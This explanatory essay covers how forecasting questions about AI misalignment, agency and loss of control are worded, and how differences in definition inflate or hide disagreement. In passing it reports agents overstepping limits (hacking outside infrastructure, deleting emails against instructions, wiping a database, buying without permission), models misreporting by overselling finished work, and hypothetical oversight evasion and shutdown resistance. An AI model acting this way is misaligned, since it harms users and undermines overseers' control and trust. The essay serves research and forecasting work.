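# Wording AI misalignment in forecasting questions and telling differences of definition from differences of belief

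## What a forecasting question about misalignment has to settle

A forecasting question about AI misalignment asks how likely an AI system is to cause some harm by acting in ways that somebody did not intend. Research institutes put such questions to panels of experts, prediction platforms open them to the public, and newspapers quote the answers, usually as a single median or range. The people answering often have different events in mind, because "misaligned", "autonomous" and "caused by AI" each have several meanings, both in everyday speech and in the research literature.

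Suppose two forecasters, Ana and Ben, assign the same probabilities to everything that could happen this century. Both see a 5% chance that an AI system seizes power against its developers' wishes, and a further 35% chance that AI, without seizing power, causes a catastrophe its developers did not intend, for instance because the software running several countries' electricity grids fails in midwinter. A survey asks them for the probability of "a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI". Ana counts only a seizure of power and answers 5%. Ben counts any AI catastrophe that the developers did not intend and answers 40%. Anyone who reads the results will see an eightfold disagreement about the risk, but Ana and Ben differ only in what they count as misaligned AI.

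### Misalignment, agency and loss of control

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims or behaves in ways that a specified party did not intend. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) calls a system aligned "to a party" if it pursues the objectives that party intends, and "developer-aligned" if it robustly pursues its developers' objectives. A shopping assistant that steers customers towards expensive products, as its developer intended, is developer-aligned but misaligned to the customer.

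Misalignment is separate from harm, though many people use the word as if it included harm. An aligned system can do damage by accident, and a misaligned one may never hurt anybody. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, distinguishes a narrow usage, in which misalignment means deviation from a specified target, from a broad one, in which a system also counts as misaligned if it produced harmful results. Companies have recently adopted the narrow usage. For example, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, from September 2026, came with six reports of "unexpected or concerning model behavior" from the preceding six months. People who follow those reports will think of misalignment as something that happens several times a year, but people who met the word in debates about human extinction may not.

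Agency is the degree to which an AI system makes and carries out plans towards goals, rather than only answering requests. A program that looks up a train time has very little agency, while one that books the journey, detects a cancellation and rebooks by another route has more. Uuk and colleagues break agency down into autonomy, goal complexity and generality, so a system can score high on one and low on another. A question about "autonomous AI" therefore needs a stated threshold, because most readers will otherwise choose their own.

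Loss of control means that humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system, but definitions differ on how severe and lasting the situation has to be. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) presents two official definitions. The European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI uses the term for risks from humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment, requires that systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". A model that nobody can shut down for a week, while engineers work on a fix they expect to succeed, fits the first definition but probably not the second.

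Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reviewed many more definitions and found no consensus. One of the broadest, in a bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, includes a system that departs from rules its operators set. An AI policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) called the concept "poorly defined to date".

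Misalignment and loss of control can also occur separately. Uuk and colleagues note that safety measures might keep a misaligned system under control, while Stix and colleagues allow for loss of control through malfunctions that involve no misalignment. People may also hand over decisions step by step until they can no longer oversee them, a "passive" loss of control that can happen without any system resisting them. A writer who puts "loss of control" in a question's title and "misaligned" in its resolution criteria has therefore combined two different questions.

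### Resolution criteria and resolvers

To make any of these concepts forecastable, a writer has to operationalize it, which means turning it into observable conditions. The resolution criteria are the written rules for which events resolve the question as yes or no. The resolver is the person, panel or source that applies them.

Forecasting questions resolve on the literal wording of their criteria, even when a closely related event occurs. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a question put to its expert panel about when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. In June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered the suspension of foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The models had already been released, so the institute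 ruled that the order did not meet the criterion. A panellist who expected governments to intervene soon could see the order as confirming that view, even though it did not resolve the question as "yes".

Gil's *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, a 2021 project at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, describes two ways criteria go wrong, one of which is ambiguity. In 2016, two people bet on whether a restaurant would "regularly" sell a dish made mainly of cultured animal product for under $100 by the end of 2021. As the date approached, they needed an arbiter to decide what "regularly" and "restaurant" meant. Platforms handle such cases by letting an arbiter rule or by annulling the question.

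Clear criteria can also produce a resolution that doesn't match what the question was meant to ask. Traders once bet on a North Korean missile launch under rules that required confirmation from the US Department of Defense. The launch happened, but the department declined to confirm the details, so the market resolved to no. Gil sees a trade-off here, since a trusted arbiter with some discretion can follow a question's intent when its wording would give the wrong result. Questions about misalignment could have the same problem, because the best evidence of what a system was pursuing may be in its developer's internal logs, and the developer may have reasons not to issue a statement.

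### Tournaments, platforms and surveys

How much of this a writer can spell out depends on where the question will appear.

Tournament organisers recruit a group, give everyone the same rules, collect written rationales (the reasons behind each probability) and score the results. Participants have time to read, so definitions can be long. In one Forecasting Research Institute project on AI risk, participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject, according to the institute's research director, Ezra Karger (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*). Even so, Karger was unsure whether careful definitions had worked. Sceptics and worried participants gave nearly the same probability that AI would "exceed the cognitive performance of humans" in at least 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, but he thought they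 might still have pictured quite different amounts of progress.

Forecasts about 2100 are also hard to score, because the outcomes won't be known in time to award prizes. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* mentions that the institute's 2022 tournament used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will answer. This gives participants a reason to interpret the question as they expect others to, which may make their interpretations more alike, though not necessarily closer to what the question's author meant.

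Public platforms and markets let ordinary users write questions, and every question is supposed to resolve. Metaculus, one of the largest, asks for questions about tangible facts that are not a matter of opinion. Its example of a poor question is "When will the United States collapse?", and its example of a better one asks for the country's score in the Freedom in the World report for 2050. The better question is easier to resolve, but it is no longer about collapse. A question about misalignment can easily lose its original subject in the same way when it is reworded to make it easier to resolve.

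A forecasting question has a short headline with longer text below it. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommend at least 100 words of background and leave tedious detail to the fine print. Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* has moderators check that the headline neither overstates nor understates the criteria, which is sensible because a hurried forecaster may read only the headline.

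*Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, describes a market on the exchange Kalshi that cost many traders money. One participant concludes that it is very hard to write criteria that are unambiguous and also match the headline. The same participant finds the average market on the platform Manifold far too vague, but suspects that Metaculus's level of precision would put many people off writing questions at all. When a question is vague, as Gil notes, people start to predict the arbiter's decision rather than the event.

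Expert surveys leave the least room for detail. Researchers want many busy people to answer, so a question is often a single sentence. Usually nobody will resolve it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reprints a question from a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers for the probability of AI advances causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". It drew 1,321 answers, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The question has no deadline and no mention of anyone's intentions. Respondents had to fill in whatever they thought was missing, and no later ruling will reveal what each of them assumed.

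### Definitional and substantive spread

A forecaster's reading of a question is what they took it to mean. The definitional spread is the part of the variation among forecasts that comes from forecasters reading the question differently. The substantive spread is the part that would remain if they all read it the same way. The spread between Ana's and Ben's forecasts is entirely definitional.

The distinction matters for medians as much as for ranges. Suppose 100 respondents all share Ana's and Ben's view of the future. If 51 of them read the question as Ana does and the rest read it as Ben does, the median is 5%. If two of those 51 switch to Ben's reading, the median jumps to 40%, though nobody's view of the future has changed. A policymaker who compared two such surveys would conclude that experts had become far more worried. Better wording can reduce definitional spread, but substantive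 spread calls for evidence and argument, and may remain even then.

Different readings of a question can hide a disagreement as well as create one. A commenter on another LessWrong thread, *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, imagines two people at a party who tell each other their averages. Both say "seven" and assume they agree, though they may have averaged completely different things. If a third forecaster, Carla, gives 40% to an AI seizing power, the published table will group her with Ben, whose probability for that event is 5%.

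Such pairs are common in current talk of "P(doom)", the probability of doom. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. The column also quotes Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, who called a P(doom) of 10% "not unreasonable". Hubinger gives an outcome and a deadline, but Hinton, as quoted, gives neither, so their similar figures may not show agreement. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), "doom" may mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or the collapse of civilisation, and there is no standard method for estimating its probability.

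Harford recalls that the psychologist Philip Tetlock's remedy for vague forecasts was to tie them to an objective measure, set a deadline and wait. Waiting is of little use if the forecast is human extinction, because nobody would be left to check it. Tetlock is now part of a project that has AI systems forecast graded losses instead, from a thousand lives or a billion pounds up to 10% of the world's population. These grades define how much harm counts and give observers something to check early, but they leave open whether the AI had to be misaligned.

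A narrow range of answers doesn't prove that respondents read the question the same way either. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 language models to one survey question. The median was 10%, and the middle 90% of estimates ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, a much narrower range than that of human experts. The estimates may be close because the models interpreted the question the same way, or because similar training text exposed them to the same often-quoted figures.

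This doesn't mean that definitions account for most of the disagreement about AI. *Why They Disagree* (2025) sorts the differences between opposing experts into causal, predictive, evaluative and definitional ones, and finds that disputes over extinction risk are mainly causal and predictive. But it compares arguments, and people who argue a case usually reveal which outcome they mean. Readers can't tell this from a percentage alone, so definitions could well account for more of the disagreement in a one-line survey than in a debate.

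### Four choices

Anyone who writes a forecasting question about misalignment has to decide whose intentions count, what behaviour or goal counts as a departure from them, what outcome counts, and what part the AI must have played in it. If the writer leaves one of these open, each forecaster will decide it separately.

If a question defines misalignment by intentions, it has to say whose, and the obvious candidates are users and developers. Jha, Švarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, describe one conception on which a system is aligned when it reliably does the tasks its users give it, and another based on the behaviour desired by users "or indeed developers". If a user asks a model to help break into a bank and the model complies against its developer's rules, the user and the developer will classify the event differently. The question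 also has to specify what counts as an intention. Großmann observes that it can be an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence or a result that the person would have endorsed. Unless the writer specifies which beforehand, almost any harm can later be called "unintended". Ben's 40% is as high as it is because hardly any developer intends a catastrophe, so "not intended by its developers" excludes very little.

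The question has to settle whether behaviour alone can count as misalignment or the system must have had an aim of its own. Großmann cites the 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which the evaluation group METR described as a "misalignment incident". One of the AI agents noted that attacking outside infrastructure was beyond the intended scope, but also that the task was otherwise impossible and that its peers were doing it. It carried on, still trying to complete its task. A forecaster who counts unauthorised means as misalignment would include this incident, but one who requires the system to have an aim of its own would not.

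Outcomes range from an inconvenience to extinction, and people disagree mainly about how to classify disempowerment. A comment under *Stop talking about p(doom)* describes two people who both think that AI will very likely disempower humanity and probably not kill everyone. One reports a P(doom) of 90% and the other 5%, because only the first counts disempowerment as doom. *Quick polls on AGI doom* notes that many longtermists, who give great weight to the far future, would regard disempowerment as an existential catastrophe even if human welfare were rising fast.

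The question also has to specify what part the AI plays in the event. The AI might act alone, give bad advice that a human follows, or serve as a weapon for someone who wants to cause harm. In the rationales that the Forecasting Research Institute collected, some panellists argued that AI is becoming so entangled with every route to catastrophe that a route without AI is hard to imagine. Others considered the non-AI routes substantial risks. The first group attributed a larger share of total catastrophic risk to AI, perhaps partly because they had a looser standard for counting AI as the cause.

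## Wording misalignment and agency

### Whose intentions count

In a hypothetical case, an insurer deploys an AI agent to process health-insurance claims and instructs it to cut payouts by a fifth. The agent's developer forbids customers to use it to deceive the public, but the agent starts rejecting valid claims on invented grounds. The insurer is pleased, so the agent is aligned if the deployer's intentions count. It is misaligned if the developer's intentions count, because the developer had forbidden this use, or if the users' intentions count, because the patients wanted an honest decision. If the agent had instead refused the instruction and paid every valid claim, it would be misaligned with the deployer's intentions and aligned with those of the developer and the users.

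Published wordings differ in whose intentions count. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) uses the intentions of a system's designers. Manifold's *Major company suffers serious damage from AI agent in 2026?* uses the deployer's intentions, requiring that company insiders activated the agent on purpose but did not intend it to damage the company. A 2021 survey of AI safety researchers by Rob Bensinger also referred to the people deploying the systems. The claims agent would fit neither the Manifold question nor the survey's wording, however many patients it harmed, because the insurer got what it wanted.

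*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the think tank CSIS, calls a system misaligned when its behaviour diverges from what "its developers or users intended". This works when developers and users want the same thing, but if they want opposite things, the system counts as misaligned whatever it does. A safer wording names one group or requires that the behaviour went against the intentions of both.

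The widest option is humanity at large. Carlsmith treats this as a separate challenge, "making AI go well", because a system could do exactly what its designers intend even if their intentions are bad. A question based on what humanity wants would be very hard to resolve, since people disagree about what they want from AI. A writer who wants to include an AI system that faithfully serves a tyrant would do better to describe the harm without using the word "misaligned".

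It can also be hard to distinguish what somebody intended from what they merely expected. Carlsmith considers a designer who thinks a system fairly likely to seek power, doesn't want it to, and deploys it anyway. He counts the result as unintended, though he concedes that this choice "isn't particularly principled". Manifold's *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause …*, a question about a million deaths, requires the AI's actions to be "not reasonably predictable by its operators" and excludes incidents where the operators knew the risks and ignored them. Suppose a company estimates a 10% chance that its next model will kill people on a huge scale, releases it, and the model does so. Carlsmith would call the killing unintended, but it probably wouldn't count under Manifold's rule. A forecaster who expects companies to be reckless should therefore give a much lower probability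 on Manifold than one who expects them to be taken by surprise. Each new warning also makes a disaster more predictable, and so less likely to count on Manifold.

Designers don't have intentions about every situation. Carlsmith suggests that the question of whether designers intended a robot to react in a particular way to an asteroid impact may have no answer. He thinks "would be unwanted" may work better in such cases, but a resolver would then have to guess what the designers would have said.

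A forecasting question is easier to resolve when its criteria refer to a written rule rather than a state of mind. For example, the criteria could require "an action that the developer's published rules prohibited at the time", which anyone can look up afterwards. But this wording excludes harms nobody thought to prohibit, and developers can affect the outcome by rewriting their rules.

### A goal, a pattern or a single act

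Carlsmith counts unintended behaviour as misaligned only when it arises from problems with the system's objectives. If an AI system trying to make money on the stock market misjudges a price, its behaviour is unintended but not misaligned, because the mistake comes from a lack of competence. An employee who gives a bad presentation has failed in the same way, whereas stealing from the company is closer to what Carlsmith means by misalignment.

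His argument about existential risk, whose premises he and others have put probabilities on, concerns a narrower class of systems. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. The rest of the argument depends on three definitions:

- Agentic planning: the system "makes and executes plans, in pursuit of objectives", using models of the world.
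- Strategic awareness: those models are good enough to represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining and keeping power over humans and the real-world environment.
- Misaligned power-seeking: "active efforts by an AI system to gain and maintain power" in ways that its designers didn't intend, because of problems with its objectives.

The Go program AlphaGo meets the definition of agentic planning but has no strategic awareness, since it models only the Go board. Carlsmith also describes an AI system that runs an electricity grid and, in certain storms, supplies only one of the two towns it should. This behaviour is misaligned and possibly very harmful, but it isn't power-seeking. It would be if the system hacked into extra computers to improve its calculations, or resisted engineers who tried to remove it.

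An outsider without access to the developer's records could observe only some of this. Acts of power-seeking are the easiest to observe. Carlsmith's examples include making backup copies, obtaining money and resisting shutdown, all of which can leave traces on other people's machines. Strategic awareness is partly testable. Carlsmith's rough standard is that the system's models would let it answer, about as well as humans can, questions such as what would happen if it had more computing power. Anyone with access to the system can ask it such questions, but a good answer doesn't prove that the system uses this knowledge when it plans. Agentic planning is even harder to observe, and Carlsmith expressly doesn't assume that people can easily detect it.

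The hardest part to observe is whether the objectives were at fault. Carlsmith has no rigorous way to separate problems with objectives from other problems. He suggests that, if necessary, people could stop talking about alignment and ask about unintended behaviour, or about catastrophic behaviour whatever its source. Doing so would bring back the problem with Ben's 40%, despite its appeal to question writers.

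Writers also can't safely swap these terms for similar ones. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matches Carlsmith's strategic awareness with "situational awareness", meaning that a system knows it is an AI and whether it is in training or deployment. A chatbot could know both without knowing how to gain power over anyone. The review notes that its claims aren't identical to Carlsmith's premises, but a forecaster who sees only one of the two terms won't see that caveat.

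A writer can ask about a pattern of behaviour instead of goals. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a 2026 post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, calls current systems misaligned "in a mundane behavioral sense" because they oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they haven't, mostly on larger or harder tasks. A few months earlier, in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic had judged most current models "pretty well aligned". The models had changed in the meantime, so the two verdicts needn't conflict. But a comment on the LessWrong version of Redwood's post suggests that some of the gap comes from people describing the same observations differently. The commenter, who works at an AI lab and sometimes calls current systems "pretty aligned", disputed none of the post's specific claims.

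A single act is the easiest of the three to check. In February or March 2026, according to Fortune (2026), an AI agent began deleting the emails of Summer Yue, whose job at Meta is to make sure that agents behave. Yue had told it not to act without approval, and it continued despite repeated instructions to stop. On a single-act definition based on the user's intentions, this was misalignment. On Carlsmith's definition, nobody can tell whether it was without knowing why the agent deleted the emails. The deletion would qualify if the agent's goal was to get rid of them, but probably not if the agent had lost track of its instructions. The three incidents in three weeks that Fortune describes as "a pattern" involved different products, so they are not evidence of a settled tendency in any one of them.

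A question can also require both an act and evidence of the goal behind it. Manifold's *AI Warning Signs* question about scams, copied from Metaculus, requires an AI system to cheat a real person out of at least $500 before 2030. Under the fine print, the system must also have shown "apparent intent to scam", judged roughly as one would judge a human. Either logs of its reasoning or an unambiguous pattern of behaviour can establish this intent, and falsehoods made up by mistake don't count. This is a sensible compromise, because courts already infer intent from conduct, but resolving the question still depends on somebody publishing the logs or investigating the conduct.

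The choice of noun matters in the same way. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, a list of warning signs, defines "deception" as systematically producing false beliefs in humans and "scheming" as covertly pursuing misaligned goals while keeping up an appearance of alignment. Transcripts might be enough to establish deception, but establishing scheming also requires evidence about goals.

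### Whether rare misbehaviour counts

If a model handles ten million tasks a day and breaks its developer's rules in one task per million, it breaks them ten times a day. A forecasting question about whether a single violation will occur would resolve yes on the first day, but one about whether systems will generally pursue unintended goals might never resolve yes.

In November 2026 this became the subject of a discussion among AI safety researchers. Rohan Subramani, posting as RohanS (2026), in *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?*, put forward three claims:

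1. Current AI systems try to strike a reasonable balance between what developers and users intend on the vast majority of inputs they see in practice. Subramani gave this about 90%.
2. That will remain true up to early superintelligences, meaning the first systems far more capable than humans. Given the first claim, Subramani put this at about 80%.
3. Even if all AI systems are like this, the existential risk from misalignment is above 10%, because of what they do on the few remaining inputs. Subramani believed this, with a 20% chance of a change of mind within six months.

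Multiplying the first two figures gives a 72% chance of a future in which AI systems are mostly aligned at least until early superintelligence. If the risk in that future is above 10%, it adds at least 7 percentage points to Subramani's total. A survey that defined a misaligned system by its usual behaviour would leave out those points, though Subramani's view of the danger would be the same.

Owen Cotton-Barratt rejected the third claim and thought that most of the risk comes from systems that consistently have large-scale unintended goals. But Cotton-Barratt also thought that rare misaligned goals make such systems more likely, perhaps by a factor of less than two. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* describes how this could happen. After its release, a model adopts misaligned goals only in some unusual context, so earlier tests miss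 them, and the misalignment then spreads. A catastrophe that happened this way would count under either definition, because the system that caused it would be consistently misaligned by the end. Whether rare misbehaviour counts therefore matters most to forecasters who, like Subramani, expect a disaster without such a spread.

Another participant, Daniel Kokotajlo, asked whether the first claim would also be true of human slaves. People under threat may nearly always do what their masters intend while wanting something entirely different. They are mostly aligned under a definition based on behaviour, but not at all under one based on goals. So question writers have to specify which of the two they are measuring, even if they state exactly how often a system may misbehave.

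Carlsmith's definitions offer two ways to specify how often misaligned behaviour must occur. A "fully aligned" system wouldn't show misaligned behaviour on any input compatible with basic physical conditions in our universe, which no observer could check. A "practically aligned" system shows none on the inputs it actually receives, which is at least a matter of historical fact. Even a single trivial misaligned act fails either standard, so Carlsmith's premise about real-world failures also requires the power-seeking to be "high-impact". His example is more than $1 trillion of damage in total.

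Carlsmith's later essays pay more attention to when a system misbehaves than to how often. *Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) focuses on "dangerous inputs", contexts in which a system could go rogue and succeed. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (Carlsmith, 2025) argues that AI systems with alien motivations can still follow instructions safely "on the inputs that matter". Question writers could make a similar distinction. Ten rule-breaking answers a day about recipes are a nuisance, but one while the model controls a power station may be much more serious, and a question about catastrophe should be worded to count only the second kind of event.

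### How much agency

Writers usually signal agency with a single word or phrase, most often "autonomously". Manifold's *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down*, which comes from a Forecasting Research Institute study, lists seven "power-seeking behaviors", each beginning with that word, including requisitioning a lot of computing power, opening a bank account and hacking. The criteria don't define "autonomously". If an agent rents servers within a budget its user approved, some forecasters will count it because no human carried out the rental. Others will count it only if nobody wanted the servers.

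A small word in that question can also matter more than the disputed one. The title refers to a shutdown "due to" power-seeking, but the criteria require only that developers try to disable the system "after" it has shown such behaviour. A company that retired an old model to save money, years after the model hacked a server during a task, would satisfy the criteria as written.

Metaculus defines autonomy more carefully in its question about AI systems that copy themselves across the internet, which Manifold reproduces as its *AI Warning Signs* question on self-replication. The copying must not rely on "continued human control". A system can still count if a victim clicks a link or if it sends data back to its creator, but not if it needs a human operator's signal to keep spreading after its release. Deliberate releases count, so a system could qualify by spreading to the required 50 devices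 just as a criminal built it to do. The question therefore measures agency but not misalignment, which is fine as long as nobody quotes its probability as a forecast of misaligned AI.

"Without human instruction" excludes more. The scam question requires confirmation that nobody explicitly instructed the system to do anything illegal, and adds that the scam "must be the AI's idea". A user may still demand $1,000 "WHATEVER IT TAKES". The difficult case is a user who hints at wanting a scam. The user gave no explicit instruction, but the fine print excludes scams that a human intended, so the resolver has to judge what the user intended as well as whether the scam was the AI's idea. Manifold's *Will an AI system autonomously access restricted high-risk systems or data* refers to intent directly, with an AI system "acting without direct human intent to cause a major breach". That wording excludes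 a breach that the user wanted but never asked for in writing, though investigators may have trouble proving that the user wanted it.

A system "evades oversight" only if someone was monitoring it, or was entitled to, and it did something to get round them. An agent that works overnight while its supervisors sleep is outside human oversight but isn't evading it. Requiring evasion brings back part of the problem of hidden goals. The most successful evasions also go unreported, so a question that depends on evasion will mostly count failed attempts.

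Yue's emails and the criminal's self-copying program show how much the phrases differ. The email agent acted autonomously and without instruction, even against it, but it hardly evaded oversight, because Yue watched the deletions happen and stopped it. The self-copying program spreads autonomously, but someone told it to, and it may evade everyone's oversight except its creator's.

Some writers avoid all three phrases and ask about permission. *AI safety forecasting questions*, a 2023 list commissioned by the funder Open Philanthropy, asks how likely a large new model is to send out "unauthorized copies of itself". Metaculus' *When will an AI gain unauthorized access to systems* (2025) adds "outside its designated environment". Permission often leaves a record, so a resolver can check it more easily than intention. Question writers still have to specify who gives it, because a user may authorise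 an agent to enter a system that belongs to someone else. The median forecast on the Metaculus question, from 14 forecasters, was at one point July 2028. Moody's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) counted three major incidents by September 2026 in which agents escaped their test environments and took unauthorised actions. The actions included breaking into online sites, so the event in the Metaculus title, read literally, had already happened.

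Moody objects to the word "rogue" because it treats software as a person and obscures other issues. The word is also a problem for question writers because it suggests misalignment, autonomy and resistance all at once. A question about deaths before 2050, submitted to Metaculus for review, is titled *Will a rogue Artificial Intelligence system, acting autonomously, cause …*. Forecasters will have to guess whether "acting autonomously" is redundant or "rogue" means something else.

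### Three conditions joined by "or"

Manifold's question *Will there be an AI loss of control incident* is about an incident in 2026 that directly causes more than $100 million in damages. Its description, which an AI wrote, lists three conditions: unintended operation, evasion of oversight and harmful autonomy. An AI system that meets any one of them counts as a loss of control.

These terms describe very different events. "Unintended operation" covers any serious bug. "Evasion of oversight" covers the cases that safety researchers worry about most. "Harmful autonomy," read literally, covers a trading program that does what its owners built it to do but ruins its counterparties.

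The rest of the description excludes the trading program, because the market resolves no if the system "was operating as designed (even if harmful)". With such cases excluded, most harmful autonomy is also unintended operation, so the third condition adds very little. A later passage restates the condition as autonomous behaviour that developers "did not anticipate or authorize". This changes the test again, because developers can anticipate behaviour they never authorised.

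Hallucinations, meaning false statements that a model makes up, are a worse problem. The description mentions a hallucinated chatbot answer that erased $100 billion in shareholder value. The developers presumably didn't intend the answer, and the damage was a thousand times the threshold, so a similar event in 2026 would seem to meet the first condition. But the description also includes hallucinations among the failures that fall short of "true loss of control". After such an event, two traders could expect opposite resolutions and each quote the description in support.

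The "or" greatly affects the probability. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance to a $100 million incident that developers didn't intend, 4% to one in which a system evades oversight, and 6% to one in which it behaves autonomously in harmful ways. The chance of at least one is between 20% and 30%, depending on how much they overlap, but the chance of an incident that meets all three conditions is at most 4%. Traders put the market at 25%, which would be an alarming probability for AI systems escaping their overseers but a fairly unremarkable one for expensive software faults.

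At least one trader had the escape in mind, commenting that it was hard to imagine a $100 million incident without enough autonomy for the system to "root itself permanently" in unsecured servers. A faulty pricing agent at a large retailer could cause such an incident without that ability. The other comments establish that incidents from before the market opened count, and nobody asks which of the three conditions matters.

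Legislators have written the same kind of list. Stix and colleagues quote the Hawley–Blumenthal bill's definition of loss of control, which joins seven conditions with "or". One concerns goals that differ from those the operators intended, another tampering with shutdown mechanisms, and the last covers any other unpredictable behaviour harmful to humanity. A broad definition may suit a law meant to have officials look into many kinds of incident, but a forecast that uses one doesn't show which kind people expect.

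To make the $100 million question about control, a writer could require both that the system took an action its developer or deployer had prohibited and that it continued or concealed the action after an authorised person tried to stop it. A separate question could cover costly faults in which the system did not resist, so that the two forecasts could be compared.

### Degrees of loss of control

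Stix and colleagues offer an alternative to a single yes-or-no definition. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official definitions of loss of control, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough for an estimate of economic damage. They then divided events into three degrees:

- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is relatively easy to contain.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain.
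- Strict loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, as in human extinction.

The line between Deviation and Bounded loss of control is a cost of $1.4 billion. A 2011 US government risk assessment treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion, and Stix and colleagues adjusted that figure for inflation. Eight of the 12 scenarios were Bounded, four were Strict and none was a Deviation, so they concluded that the literature doesn't use "loss of control" for events that small.

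They plot damage on a logarithmic scale from 0 to 100, where $550 trillion scores 100:

position = 100 × log₁₀(damage in dollars) / log₁₀(550 trillion)

The $1.4 billion line is at 62 on this scale. Manifold's $100 million is at 54, below the line, and Carlsmith's $1 trillion is at 81, well inside the Bounded range. An incident that cost $500 million could therefore resolve the Manifold question yes, while Stix and colleagues would call it a Deviation rather than loss of control. The same 2011 assessment used $100 million for earthquakes, floods and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure, so choosing that figure instead would have put the line where Manifold has it.

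Two real incidents fit some definitions but not others. A coding agent wiped a company's production database after being explicitly told not to change anything, and OpenAI's Operator agent bought something when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. Both incidents fit the Hawley–Blumenthal bill's definition. They also fit a broad reading of the European Union's code, since the users couldn't "reliably direct" the system, though Stix and colleagues doubt that the code's drafters intended that reading. They don't fit the International AI Safety Report's definition, because people regained control easily, and neither comes near $1.4 billion.

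The degrees are useful for questions with several thresholds. However, Stix and colleagues describe them by both severity and persistence, meaning how hard it is to stop the harm, but use the same dollar estimate for both. A fault that engineers fix within an hour would therefore count as Bounded if that hour cost $2 billion. Questions that use the degrees should add a separate test of containment, for example that authorised staff tried to stop the system and failed for at least three days. A pure malfunction can also reach any of the degrees, so a question about misaligned AI still needs one option from each group in the table.

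| Option | What it includes | What it leaves out | How observable it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's intentions | Behaviour the developer didn't want, even if the customer did | Harm the developer intended | Fairly good where published rules exist, otherwise dependent on the developer's word |
| Deployer's intentions | Agents that damage or disobey the organisation running them | Harm to others that suits the deployer | Moderate, since instructions and contracts are often private |
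| User's intentions | Ignored requests and unwanted actions | Harm the user asked for | Good if the user releases the conversation |
| Humanity's intentions | AI that faithfully serves bad aims | Little, depending on who interprets them | Poor, because no agreed source exists |
| A goal inside the system | Competent pursuit of unintended aims, including hidden ones | Bugs, confusion and honest mistakes | Poor without reasoning logs or internal tests |
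| A pattern of behaviour | Frequent cheating or overselling, whatever the cause | Rare acts, even disastrous ones | Good with many samples and a stated rate |
| A single act | Any prohibited act, however rare | Aims the system never acts on | Best of the three, if someone reports the act |
| "Autonomously" | Action without step-by-step human control, including tasks a human assigned | Harm by systems that only advise | Moderate, and only if the criteria define the word |
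| "Without human instruction" | Acts that nobody requested | Requested harm, and hinted harm if human intent also disqualifies | Good if investigators obtain the prompts |
| "Evades oversight" | Concealment and resistance to monitoring or shutdown | Open misbehaviour and unsupervised accidents | Moderate for failed attempts, poor for successful ones |

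## Wording the outcome and the AI's part in causing it

Many forecasting exercises avoid the word "misaligned" and have participants estimate how likely AI is to cause some outcome, such as the death of a tenth of humanity. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) with 80 superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven record on short-range questions, and 89 experts. For one question, participants estimated how likely it was that, by 2100, "artificial intelligence will cause" humanity to die out or to shrink to fewer than 5,000 people. The median estimate was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts, according to Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the institute.

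Such wording lets people check the answer. A resolver can count deaths without a developer's internal logs, and nobody has to decide what the system was trying to do or whose intentions matter.

The drawback is that very different events all count. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes six ways in which AI does harm. Harm by design, misuse and attacks on AI systems are intentional, while AI failures, failures of human oversight and "integration harm" are not. A catastrophe from any of these could count as caused by AI, but only some such catastrophes would involve misalignment.

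Suppose Dana sees an 8% chance that terrorists kill a tenth of humanity with a virus that an AI system helped them design, and a 2% chance that a misaligned system kills that many. Emil gives the first outcome 2% and the second 8%. A question worded to cover both outcomes hides this substantive disagreement, because both of them answer 10%. They would disagree about what to do, since better alignment with developers' aims would remove most of the risk Emil sees but perhaps not much of the risk Dana sees.

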